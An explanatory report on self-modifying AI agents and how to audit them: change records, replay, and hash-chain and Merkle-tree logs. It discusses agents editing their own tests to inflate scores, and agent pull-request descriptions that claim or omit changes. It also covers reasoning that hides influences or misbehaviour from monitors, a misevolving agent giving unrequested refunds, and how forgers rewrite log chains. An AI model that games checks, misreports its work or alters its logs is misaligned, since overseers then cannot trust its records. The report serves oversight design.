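# Audit Trails and Behavioural Drift Monitoring for Self-Modifying AI Systems

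## What a self-modifying AI system is

A self-modifying AI system is one whose own operation makes lasting changes to the parts that determine its later behaviour. Most such systems today are agents, which combine a large language model with software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by running commands or editing files. An agent modifies itself when it stores a lesson from one job and applies it in the next, or when it rewrites its own code.

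Programs that alter their own instructions while they run have a long history in computer science, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the AI version to Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the paper's co-authors, who in 1987 described a system that generates and evaluates modified descendants of itself. His Gödel Machine of 2003, a theoretical design, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. Present-day agents change themselves on much weaker grounds, such as a better score on some test tasks, a correction from a user, or the model's own judgement that something is worth keeping. Because these changes are not proven to be improvements, somebody has to be able to check them afterwards.

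### The update rule

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write the process as a function. Let θ stand for all the changeable components of the system together. Let τ, the trajectory, be the sequence of observations and actions from one task, and let r be the feedback on that task, which may be a score or a written critique and may come from outside or from the system itself. One step of self-modification is then

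θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

and θ′ is the system that meets the next task. (Papers on neural networks usually reserve θ for the weights alone; Gao and colleagues use Π for the whole system.) The function f is the update procedure. It can be a training algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers, or something as plain as a request to the model to write down what it learned.

Ren and colleagues use a slightly more general rule, in which an update may draw on all earlier versions, not only the latest. This matters when a system can branch off from an earlier version, as some research systems do. The versions then form a tree, and the current version's lineage is the path from it back to the root.

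A change must be lasting to count as self-modification. While an agent works, it builds up plans, cached computations and short-term working memory. Ren and colleagues class these as execution state, which the agent usually discards when the task ends, so an agent that changes its plan halfway through a task has not modified itself. Gao and colleagues also require that the change persist and that it come from experience, that the system be able to start learning on its own initiative, and that the aim be better performance. For auditing, it seems wiser to drop the last condition, because an edit that makes the system worse affects later behaviour just as much and is the kind an auditor most wants to find.

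### The parts that can change

The weights are the numerical parameters that training sets inside the neural network. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on the model's own daily use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, runs the new version through test suites and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours. Cursor's engineers built and run this loop, so the case is close to an ordinary software update, but the rule still applies because the trajectories and the feedback come from the model's own work.

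Instructions are standing text that the model reads before it starts a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. Users normally write this file, but they can also ask Claude to add a rule to it, and the agent then edits its own instructions. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) describes a running agent with more freedom, called Aineko, which can edit the files that set out its own character.

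Memory is what the agent keeps from earlier work. Claude Code's auto memory feature lets Claude write notes for itself about the user's preferences and corrections, the state of a project and where to find outside information. The notes are plain text files that the user can read, edit or delete.

Tools are the programs and stored routines that an agent can call. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the company Nous Research, writes routines known as skills. *Agentic Software* (2026) reports that when a skill falls short in use, the agent patches it without human intervention. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* page makes the same claim. The project has more than 179,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to *Agentic Software*.

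The remaining parts a system can modify are its workflow, the order in which an agent does things, and its code, the program that makes it do them. Much of this lies in the harness, the software around a model that supplies its context, runs its tools and stores its state. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) let DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with fixed weights, rewrite the harness through which it played a set of text-based games, as well as its strategy for rewriting the harness. Progress scores rose by 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI and 15.0 on MiniHack, but did not improve on the hardest game, which was beyond the model's ability.

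Zhou kept the outermost layer of the program fixed, and kept the scores and the split between training and test tasks out of the agent's control. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the prompt that sets an agent to work on its own code similarly forbids it to modify tests or evaluation infrastructure. These restrictions are needed because an agent that can edit its own tests can raise its scores without learning anything.

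A gate is a check outside the system that determines whether a proposed change is kept. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent writes the update, and a separate program accepts it only if it improves the targeted behaviour without worsening performance on a set of protected cases. That program also retests the accumulated updates together. The test Cursor runs before each release is also a gate.

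Large companies apparently make little use of self-modifying systems. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents*, a position paper from July 2026, describes agents in large enterprise deployments as "fundamentally static" because developers freeze weights, prompts, tools and harness at release and make each improvement by hand. The paper argues for infrastructure that would change this, so a sharp contrast helps its case, and Composer is a counterexample to the claim about frozen weights. However, the defaults in Claude Code also suggest limited use. Auto memory is on in sessions on a user's own machine and, with one exception, off in self-hosted environments.

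Agents that change their own memory and skills are already common among individual users. Agents that rewrite their own workflow or harness code, such as Zhou's or the Darwin Gödel Machine, are still found mostly in research, as are "hyperagents", which can also change their own procedure for making changes. At least one commercial product is retrained from live use, under the company's control.

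### Three lookalikes

An agent's behaviour depends on its components, its environment and chance. If it behaves differently today than it did last month, any of these could be the cause, and even if its components have changed, the system may not have changed them itself.

A developer's update can change a system's components without f changing them. For example, many software projects contain a file named AGENTS.md with instructions for coding agents. Claude Code can read this file directly only from version 2.1.277 on, and by default does so only if the project has no CLAUDE.md. A user who installs that version may find the agent following rules that had been in the project, unread, for months. A log of the agent's own edits would not record this change.

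An AI system's behaviour can vary randomly even when its components have not changed. Gao and colleagues define an agent's policy as a function that takes an observation and returns a probability distribution over next actions. Two runs of an unchanged system are therefore two draws from the same distribution, and can differ considerably. Self-modification matters for behaviour when it shifts this distribution, and a single unusual run cannot show that the distribution has shifted.

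Under the same definitions, the environment includes both the user and the computer on which the agent works. If a website changes its layout or a user starts to write vaguer requests, the agent will act differently even though none of its components have changed. The boundary between environment and component can be unclear. Claude Code loads instruction files from the folder in which the user launches it and from every folder above, so one installation follows different rules in different projects. It seems best to count an instruction file as part of the environment while it is in a folder and as a component once the agent has loaded it. Anyone comparing two versions of such an agent has to launch both from the same folder.

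### Two hard cases

An agent that only adds notes to its memory falls under the update rule, as does a program that rewrites its own source, even though the agent's weights, instructions, tools and code stay the same. Gao and colleagues count memory, along with the underlying model, among the things that fix the agent's policy, so a note that the model will read next week changes what it is likely to do then.

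Writing a log file does not make a program self-modifying, because a log that never feeds back into the agent's work has no effect on its later behaviour. The distinction can be fine even within one product. Claude Code loads the opening part of its memory index, MEMORY.md, into every conversation, so that part clearly belongs to θ. More detailed notes in separate files influence only the sessions in which Claude opens them. Transcripts of old sessions also stay on disk for a while, but they are only records unless something feeds them back to the model. Anthropic stresses that Claude treats notes as context and may fail to follow them, but partial influence on later behaviour is enough to meet the definition. An agent that only takes notes is therefore self-modifying, in one component, if it reads them.

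The harder case is an AI laboratory whose models write most of its code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings behind the second.

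The share of code that Claude writes does not settle whether it is modifying itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) uses the test of whether a change lastingly alters how the agent solves later tasks. Much of the code at a software company, such as a billing page, does not change Claude at all, but code used to train the next model or added to the present model's harness can. Ren and colleagues distinguish agents that edit their own components directly from agents that produce material, such as training data or evaluations, which a separate procedure then uses to build the changed version. A model that helps to build its successor is close to the second kind.

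Whether a system is self-modifying depends on who decides what persists. Gao and colleagues tie self-evolution to the "locus of autonomy" and contrast it with pipelines in which engineers curate the data and schedule the updates. As long as people at the laboratory choose the projects, approve the changes and decide on release, the new model is a developer's update, even if an earlier model did much of the work. The laboratory as a whole, including its people, does modify itself, but only in the sense that any firm does when it improves its own tools. The classification would change if models took over the decisions that people now make, and this could happen gradually, with no single date marking the change. A record of which model version wrote which part of its successor's training code would be useful well before that happens.

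### Two questions

One can ask what changed in any of these systems and how its behaviour changed. The first question concerns θ, and records of edits can answer it. The second requires a baseline, which is the reference version or behaviour used for comparison with later behaviour. It usually also requires a probe set, a set of test tasks run repeatedly to compare behaviour across versions. Answering one question does not necessarily answer the other.

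A system can modify itself without changing its behaviour, as Claude Code's memory index, MEMORY.md, shows. At the start of a conversation, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the file, whichever limit comes first. If Claude adds a note below that point, the note is stored and appears in a comparison of the file's two versions. The program warns Claude that the file is too long, but unless somebody shortens it, the next session starts as it would have without the note.

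Tallam ran a small experiment that shows the reverse. The model, gpt-4.1-mini, started with a written self-description that prescribed careful, bounded reasoning with attention to uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that prescribed concise, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories under the new text, and then restored the original. A second model scored the agent's answers to five ambiguous tasks, such as how to handle a suspicious payment, for the decisive style. The score was 2.0 for the untouched agent, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0)). Anyone who inspected only the self-description would have found the original text and reported no change.

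The memory had changed, and a reviewer could have read it. Tallam argues that reading it would not have shown how strongly it would steer the agent's decisions, and that weights cannot be usefully read at all, so only behaviour reveals the change. It is less certain how far the experiment supports a lasting effect of memory. It used one model family and five tasks, and the untouched agent had no memories, so the mere presence of extra text might account for part of the difference. A follow-up by Tallam with two models and 240 responses measured the distance between texts instead of asking a judge, and again found that most of the shift remained after the self-description was restored. It also lacked a condition that restored the description and emptied the memory, and Tallam concedes that it cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Under either explanation, the agent's behaviour had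 not returned to baseline when its self-description had.

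## What a record of a change has to contain

A log of edits to the self-description in Tallam's experiment would have shown one change and its reversal. An investigator with a log that also covered memory would at least have known where to look.

A change record is a log entry that states what changed, when and why, which process made the change, and which earlier version it started from. An audit trail is the ordered set of these records and of related events, such as tests and approvals, kept so that a person outside the system can reconstruct what happened. It is harder than it looks to establish what changed and when, and harder still to establish why.

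### What changed

For text and code, the natural record is a diff, which lists the lines that an edit added and removed. A person can read the diff to see precisely what changed, and anyone who also has the earlier version can rebuild the later one exactly. The edit's effect may still be hard to foresee, since changing one word in an instruction can alter thousands of conversations.

The diff has to come from comparing the files, because an agent's own description of its edits may be wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) from five coding agents. Its consistency score combined three rough signals: whether the description's length fitted the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had really changed, and whether its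 wording suited the type of task. By this measure, 1.7% of the descriptions were seriously inconsistent with the code, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also read 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming a change that was not in the code, and another 22.0% left out significant changes.

The 1.7% figure is rough. On 600 pull requests that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the score identified only 55% of the misaligned descriptions, and about a quarter of those it flagged were acceptable. For an audit, the omissions are probably worse than the false claims, because a reviewer who looks for a promised change will notice that it is missing but is unlikely to look for a change the description leaves out.

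If an agent's memory consists of text, a write to it also has a readable diff, but the diff is a weaker guide to behaviour. Some agents store whole past episodes and retrieve the ones that resemble the current task. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested one such mechanism, from a system called AgentNet. A new episode affects only the tasks for which the harness retrieves it, and it may displace an older episode that the model would otherwise have seen. A memory log therefore needs to record both the writes and which entries the harness showed the model on each task. It also needs to keep deleted entries, because if an agent condenses twenty notes into one, only the log can still hold what the summary left out.

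A weight update has no readable diff. Subtracting the old weights from the new gives a list of up to billions of small numbers, none of which has a meaning a reader could state, because each output depends on a great many weights that also contribute to many other outputs. Engineers therefore have to record the update indirectly. They save the new weights as a checkpoint and identify it by a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. They also record the parent checkpoint, the training data and the configuration, which includes the training code, the definition of the reward, the number of steps and the random seeds.

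The checkpoint lets someone restore the version, and the data and configuration help explain how it came about. Keeping only the data and configuration is risky because retraining may not reproduce the exact weights. For a system on a five-hour cycle, like Cursor's Composer, a full record could mean four or five checkpoints a day, each with its own batch of user interactions, some of which may be too private to keep for long.

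Even a full training record can fail to show how training changed a model's behaviour. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a single model invents coding tasks, solves them, and trains on the results. Every model they tested scored lower on safety benchmarks after this training, though someone reading the training data would have found only programming exercises.

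### When it changed

The order of changes matters more than their timestamps, because the same edits in a different order can produce a different system. Suppose an agent adds a refund rule to its instructions and later deletes every rule about refunds. It ends up with no refund rule, but it would still have one if the deletion had come first. Timestamps don't reliably show the order when several computers are involved, because their clocks disagree slightly and two entries can carry the same time. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon in which a single process writes each agent's log and gives every entry a number as well as a timestamp.

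Version numbers show a version's ancestry only if each version descends from the one before it. In a system that can branch, version 7 may descend from version 3 and contain none of the edits in versions 4 to 6. Naming the parent version in the record removes this ambiguity. It also exposes stale edits. If an agent drafts an edit against version 12 and the harness applies it to version 14, the result is a combination that nobody has examined.

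Records still need clock times to match changes with events outside the log, such as a wave of complaints or a model provider's update. Each change needs more than one time, because an agent may write an edit at two o'clock and a gate may accept it at three, while a session that began at noon runs under the old text until the evening. L3M assembles an agent's system prompt when the agent starts and stores it as the first entry in its log, so a reader can see which instructions the agent was working under even if the file has since changed.

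An undone change should stay in the log. When someone rewinds an L3M agent to an earlier turn, the harness adds an entry that marks the boundary and leaves the abandoned entries in place. The harness also stores each entry before starting the action it authorises, so after a crash the log should still contain every action that was started, though the outcome of an action may be unknown.

### Three senses of "why"

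A log can record three different things as the "why" of a change. The trigger is the event that started the update procedure, such as a failed task or a complaint. The stated reason is the model's written justification for the change. The acceptance evidence is whatever the gate based its decision to keep the change on, such as test scores before and after.

The event that prompts a change, the agent's explanation for it, and the reason it is kept can be entirely different. An agent might edit its instructions after a customer complains about a late parcel, explain that the new wording is clearer, and keep the edit because a satisfaction score rose by two points. A log with a single field for the reason could contain any of the three, and a reader would not know which.

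The trigger is the easiest part to record, because the harness can log it without querying the model. Each entry points to the event that triggered the change, so a reader can trace the sequence back. But the pointer shows only what started the process, and the agent might have made the same edit after any other task that day.

Acceptance evidence takes its strictest form in the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only with a proof of benefit. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program p that contains a problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*, and a proof. It continues until a proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. In slightly simplified notation, this has the form

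u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

where s is the machine's internal state, Env is the state of its environment, u is the expected future reward and t₁ is a particular moment. The switchbit is a single bit that sets off the rewrite. The left side is thus the value of running *switchprog* at t₁, and the right side is the value of leaving p alone. An unchanged p would go on searching, so the right side already includes any better rewrite that it might find later. From this Schmidhuber concludes that an accepted rewrite is globally optimal, in the sense that waiting for another one is worth less, provided that the axioms are consistent.

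The theorem holds only for the state at t₁, so before the machine switches, it checks that enough time remains to set the bit before t₁. Ordinary test results have the same limitation, since a score measured on version 12 is not evidence about an edit to version 14. The record therefore has to identify the parent version to which the acceptance evidence applies.

Nobody would have to trust the machine to trust the proof, because only six instructions can alter the proof and none of them can insert an invalid step. The guarantee depends on the axioms, however, which describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the rewards. If the utility function leaves out something people care about, every proof leaves it out as well. A shop that wanted a proof about a refund rule would need axioms for how customers respond to refunds, and it is hard to see where those would come from.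 The machine must also skip every useful rewrite whose benefit it cannot prove, either because the axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or storage. Today's gates mostly use test scores, which are much easier to obtain but are much weaker evidence than a proof.

The design does not provide for keeping its proofs. The proof sits in ordinary storage, and the searcher clears it before trying the next proof technique. The accepted rewrite may also overwrite almost everything, so an auditor would need a copy outside the machine.

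### Do stated reasons match what drove the change?

Language models readily produce reasons, so a log will usually contain plenty of them. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why they might be wrong. When a model explains an answer, it performs a new computation that starts from the answer already given. This computation is not guaranteed to use whatever led to the answer, and may instead construct a plausible story.

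*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a testable definition of a faithful explanation. An experimenter inserts some factor Δ into the model's input. Let I = 1 if the insertion changes the model's decision and 0 if it does not, and let M = 1 if the explanation mentions Δ and 0 if it does not. The explanation is faithful if M = I. It is therefore unfaithful if it omits a factor that changed the decision or mentions one that did not.

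*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) looked for hidden factors in the answers of 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without help and then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a supposed leak of the answer key. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the option that a written hint had suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

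The percentages depend heavily on the method. A different classifier gave 82.6% on the same cases. Chen and colleagues had earlier found 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young found 74.8% and attributes part of the gap to blunter hints. Young also ran each question only once with each hint and once without, so chance may account for some of the switches.

One hint was a statement that the model had picked a certain option in an earlier conversation. Models that followed this hint acknowledged it only 35.5% of the time, the lowest rate of any written hint. An agent with a memory constantly gets this kind of message when it reads its own notes. If the result carries over to such agents, which nobody has shown, they will often not mention their notes when they explain their actions.

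It also matters which text the log keeps. A cruder count, based on keywords, found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt may also explain it, since it told the models to select exactly one answer and gave them little reason to add anything. In either case, a log that stores only the final answer loses most of the acknowledgements.

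Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the opposite failure, a stated reason that did not affect the choice. Small open models chose between candidates with short written profiles, then named a fact that a rejected candidate's profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. In one set of runs, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length (odds ratio 3.57, interval 1.54 to 8.26), but a second set with other models did not confirm the effect. The clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence had more influence in the profile the model had complained about than in one it had not mentioned, so the complaints were apparently more reliable about which rival mattered than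 about what that rival lacked.

There is also evidence in favour of stated reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They took 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two features. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The measure is

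NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 76%, for instance, NSG is 0.06 / 0.30 = 20%, which means that they removed a fifth of the errors. The actual values ran from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones, so the models seem to have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

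Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved.

These findings are compatible, because an explanation can be informative on average and still omit the one influence an auditor is looking for. Larger models can't be relied on to remove the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, but Young found no clear relation with size, and Mayne and colleagues found one in some open model families and none among proprietary models.

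More capable models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, estimate that GPT-5.5, without writing any reasoning, succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person more than three minutes. According to the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Still, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* maintains that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, which is a good reason to keep it.

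A log should record the model's stated reason for a change as the model's own account, in a separate field from the trigger and the evidence, along with any chain of thought. It should also keep the full input, so that an investigator can test the stated reason by removing the factor the model cited, or one it did not, and checking whether the model still proposes the same change.

### Rebuilding the system from its log

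In most software the program changes its state and then, separately, writes a line to a log. If a programmer forgets the second step, the state changes and the log does not. Event sourcing reverses the arrangement. As *ESAA* (2026) explains it, the program records every change as an event in a log that only grows, and it computes the current state from these events. If S₀ is the starting state and eₙ is the nth event, then

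Sₙ = apply(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ)

and anyone with S₀ and the log can recompute the state at any point. A bank balance works like this, as the sum of all deposits and withdrawals. In ESAA's version, the agent can only propose a diff, and an ordinary deterministic program checks it, logs it and applies it.

In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) builds an agent framework, ActiveGraph, on this principle. Every event has an identifier, a type, its content, the actor that produced it, a timestamp and a caused_by field that points to the event that triggered it. Small programs called behaviours wait for events of a certain kind, call a model or a tool when one arrives, and write the results back as new events. In the demonstration, agents researched three fictional companies and wrote a memo on each. The run produced 671 events, including the results of 103 model calls, and a reader can trace a claim in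 a memo back to the model request that produced it. The log contains everything that went into the request, but it doesn't show which part made the model write the claim.

ActiveGraph can also fork a run. The fork copies the events up to a chosen point and then continues independently, so anyone can verify the two runs' shared history by comparing event identifiers. Nakajima argues that this suits self-improving agents especially well because a change to the agent's rules is itself an event. One could fork the run when the agent proposes a change, apply the change only in the fork, and compare the outcomes. He states that he has not built a self-improving agent on ActiveGraph or measured the benefit.

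The idea is plausible, but the comparison may cost more than it seems. Forking saves money because ActiveGraph reuses stored model responses for the shared history. After the fork, every request that includes a changed instruction needs a new response from the model. Each side of the fork also needs many runs because results vary by chance. Nakajima also lists as limits that replay starts from the first event, even in a run of a million events, and that the framework does not settle how to order events when several agents write at once.

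### Replay when outputs are random

Chance variation also complicates replay, since the same request can produce a different edit the second time. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable next word fragment, does not fully solve this. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs can still differ between runs because of limited numerical precision. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, calls this explanation incomplete, because a graphics processor that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result. In the lab's account, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises, outputs differ because a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor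 adds numbers. With rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum, so an agent's output can depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

According to a summary of the post on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one prompt run 1,000 times on standard software produced 80 different completions. With software that made the calculation independent of batch size, it produced only one. This reduced throughput by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). That loss may shrink, but companies that rent a model also face the risk that the provider may put a new checkpoint behind the same model name without announcing it, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out.

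ActiveGraph avoids all this by recording what the model returned. It stores each response under a hash of the complete request, and on replay it looks up the response instead of calling the model again. In strict mode it reruns the behaviours, compares the new events with the old ones, and reports an error at the first mismatch. This catches, for example, a behaviour with a hidden dependence on the time of day. L3M does the same for the small programs that decide how an agent reacts to incoming events, so a replay reads the recorded decisions instead of rerunning the programs.

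Replay of this kind reconstructs what happened. Finding out what the agent would do with a different input requires calling the model again many times, so the log needs the exact request, the model version and the sampling settings. A log can easily omit some of this information. L3M, for example, adds a short set of notes to each request, which depends on the model receiving it, and does not log them. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a request exactly also requires those notes and the version of the software that formatted it.

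### A refund rule, recorded in full

Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that learns from its memory that refunds go with good ratings, and starts to offer refunds nobody requested. Suppose an online shop's agent also writes a refund rule into its own instructions. A full change record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Later question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 212 | Which changes came before and after this one? |
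| Component | Instructions, file refunds.md | Where should a reviewer look? |
| Parent version | Version 41, with hash | Which text did the agent edit, and what would undoing the edit restore? |
| New version | Version 42, with hash | Is the file in use today the one that this edit produced? |
| Diff | One line added: "If an item under $40 arrives damaged, refund it at once and do not ask for a photo." | What exactly is different? |
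| Author | The agent, in session 5518, with its model and harness versions | Did the system change itself, or did a developer change it? |
| Other components | Memory version 118, tools version 9 | What else was shaping the agent's behaviour? |
| Times | Proposed 14:02, accepted 14:09, in force for sessions from 14:10 on 3 March | Which customers did the agent serve under the rule? |
| Trigger | Event 88310: a five-star rating after a refund for a broken lamp | What set the update procedure going? |
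| Stated reason | "Photo requests frustrate customers and delay a solution," with the chain of thought | How did the model justify the rule, and can somebody test that? |
| Acceptance evidence | 60 test conversations on versions 41 and 42: average rating up from 4.1 to 4.5, all privacy cases passed | Why did the rule persist, and what did nobody measure? |
| Approval | Automatic, gate version 5 | Did a person see the change? |
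| Model calls | Full requests, settings and responses | Can somebody replay the edit, or test it with a different input? |

Six weeks later the shop finds that its spending on refunds has doubled. An analyst can use the times in the record to separate the conversations under the new rule from the earlier ones. The acceptance evidence covers ratings and privacy but not the cost of refunds, so the gate could not have caught the problem. The trigger was a single happy customer, whom the stated reason does not mention. To find out whether that customer's rating mattered, the analyst can remove it from the stored request and run the request fifty times to see how often the agent still proposes the rule. If it nearly always does, the rating was probably incidental, and the analyst would next examine memory version 118, which contains a history of well-received refunds.

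The log should also include the proposals that the gate rejected. Suppose a bad rule has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, and the agent proposes it again after each rejection. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the log contained only the successful attempt, the rule would look the same as one that had passed the first time.

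## Whether the record can be trusted

The shop in the refund example could find out what its agent had done because record 212 was still in the log, unaltered and correct, but nothing guarantees this. An agent that can edit its own instructions may also be able to edit the log of those edits, and a company that fears an inspection may want to alter the log too.

Trust in a log depends on four properties. A log has integrity if no entry has changed since the recorder wrote it. It is complete if it has an entry for every event within the recorder's scope. It is true if the entries match what happened. It is independent if the system it describes cannot write to the recorder, change its output or switch it off.

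A log can have integrity, accuracy or completeness without the other two. Suppose an agent keeps its own log and enters "all tests passed" without running any tests. If nobody alters the entry afterwards, the log has integrity but is false. If the agent instead describes its edits accurately but leaves one out, the log's entries are true but the log is incomplete. A reader would not notice either problem from the log.

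Without independence, the log's accuracy depends on the good behaviour of the system it is meant to check. Independence does not guarantee the other properties, though, because a recorder beyond the agent's reach can still have a bug or miss some of what the agent does.

Whether an entry is true also depends on exactly what it records. If a model writes that the tests passed and the harness logs this sentence as the model's output, the entry is true even if the tests failed, because the model did write that sentence. A hurried reader will still take it as a test result, so the log should get test results from the program that ran the tests.

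### A hash chain in four entries

The usual protection for integrity is a hash chain. The recorder computes a hash for each entry from the entry's own content and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the ith entry, H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

For an example that can be worked by hand, let H(r, h) be the last two digits of r + 7h, and let h₀ be 0. The shop's agent changes its own refund limit four times, to $20, $75, $30 and $45. Someone later changes the $75 in the record to $25 to hide it.

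| Entry | Original limit | Original hash | Forged limit | Hash that fits the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 20 | $20 | 20 |
| 2 | $75 | 15 | $25 | 65 |
| 3 | $30 | 35 | $30 | 85 |
| 4 | $45 | 90 | $45 | 40 |

If the forger changes only the amount, an auditor who recomputes the second hash gets 25 + 7 × 20 = 165, which gives 65, but the log has 15. If the forger also replaces the 15 with 65, the second entry passes but the third fails, because 30 + 7 × 65 = 485, which gives 85, and the log has 35. Each repair moves the mismatch to the next entry.

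The mismatch disappears once the forger has recalculated the hashes through the last entry. The resulting log, with hashes 20, 65, 85 and 40, passes every check and contains no sign of forgery. Removing entries from the end is even easier. If the forger deletes the fourth entry, the first three still form a valid chain, and no hash needs changing.

Both tricks fail if a copy of the latest hash is kept where the forger can't change it, for instance with an outside auditor. An auditor who noted that the hash was 90 will see that the rewritten chain ends in 40 and the shortened one in 35. The copy protects only the entries that existed when the recorder sent it. If the recorder sends the hash once an hour, a forger can still rewrite any entries added since the last copy.

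With the toy function, a forger could change the fourth limit to $95, which would bring the last hash back to 90 and make it match the auditor's copy. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has a 256-bit output, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same output.

Digital signatures also help, but an agent that holds the signing key can rewrite the chain and sign the new version.

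### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

A hash chain is awkward for an outside auditor who wants to check a single entry. To confirm that entry 212 belongs to a log of a million entries, the auditor has to recompute every later hash, and so needs every later entry, including those the company would rather keep private.

A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s, lets an auditor check one log entry without reading the others. With four entries, the recorder first hashes each one to get L₁ to L₄, then hashes these in pairs, A = H(L₁, L₂) and B = H(L₃, L₄), and finally computes the root, R = H(A, B). To check the third entry, an auditor who holds R needs only that entry, L₄ and A. The auditor computes L₃ from the entry, B from L₃ and L₄, and the root from A and B, then compares the result with R. Each additional hash doubles the number of entries the log can hold, so twenty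 are enough for a log of 1,048,576 entries.

An auditor can also use the tree to check that new entries were added without changing the old ones. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight, and its root changes from R to R′. The old tree forms the left half of the new one, so R′ = H(R, S), where S is the hash of the right half. The recorder gives S to the auditor, who combines it with R. If the result matches R′, the first four entries are unchanged. The same method works for other log sizes but needs a few more hashes. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specified public logs of this kind for the certificates that identify websites.

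A dishonest operator can also keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to customers. Each log would pass every check. Outside witnesses guard against this by signing a new root only after verifying that it extends the last root they signed. If there are five witnesses and readers accept a root only with three signatures, two conflicting logs can't both be accepted unless at least one witness signs both. A witness needs to store only the latest root and never has to see an entry, so witnessing takes few resources, and a company can recruit witnesses without revealing its data.

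None of this makes an entry true. If an agent logs a false test result, the tree will preserve it perfectly.

### A proposed format for agents' logs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but according to Sharif (2026), no standard specifies how an autonomous agent should do so. Sharif's proposal, *Agent Audit Trail*, is an Internet-Draft, a working document on the site of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

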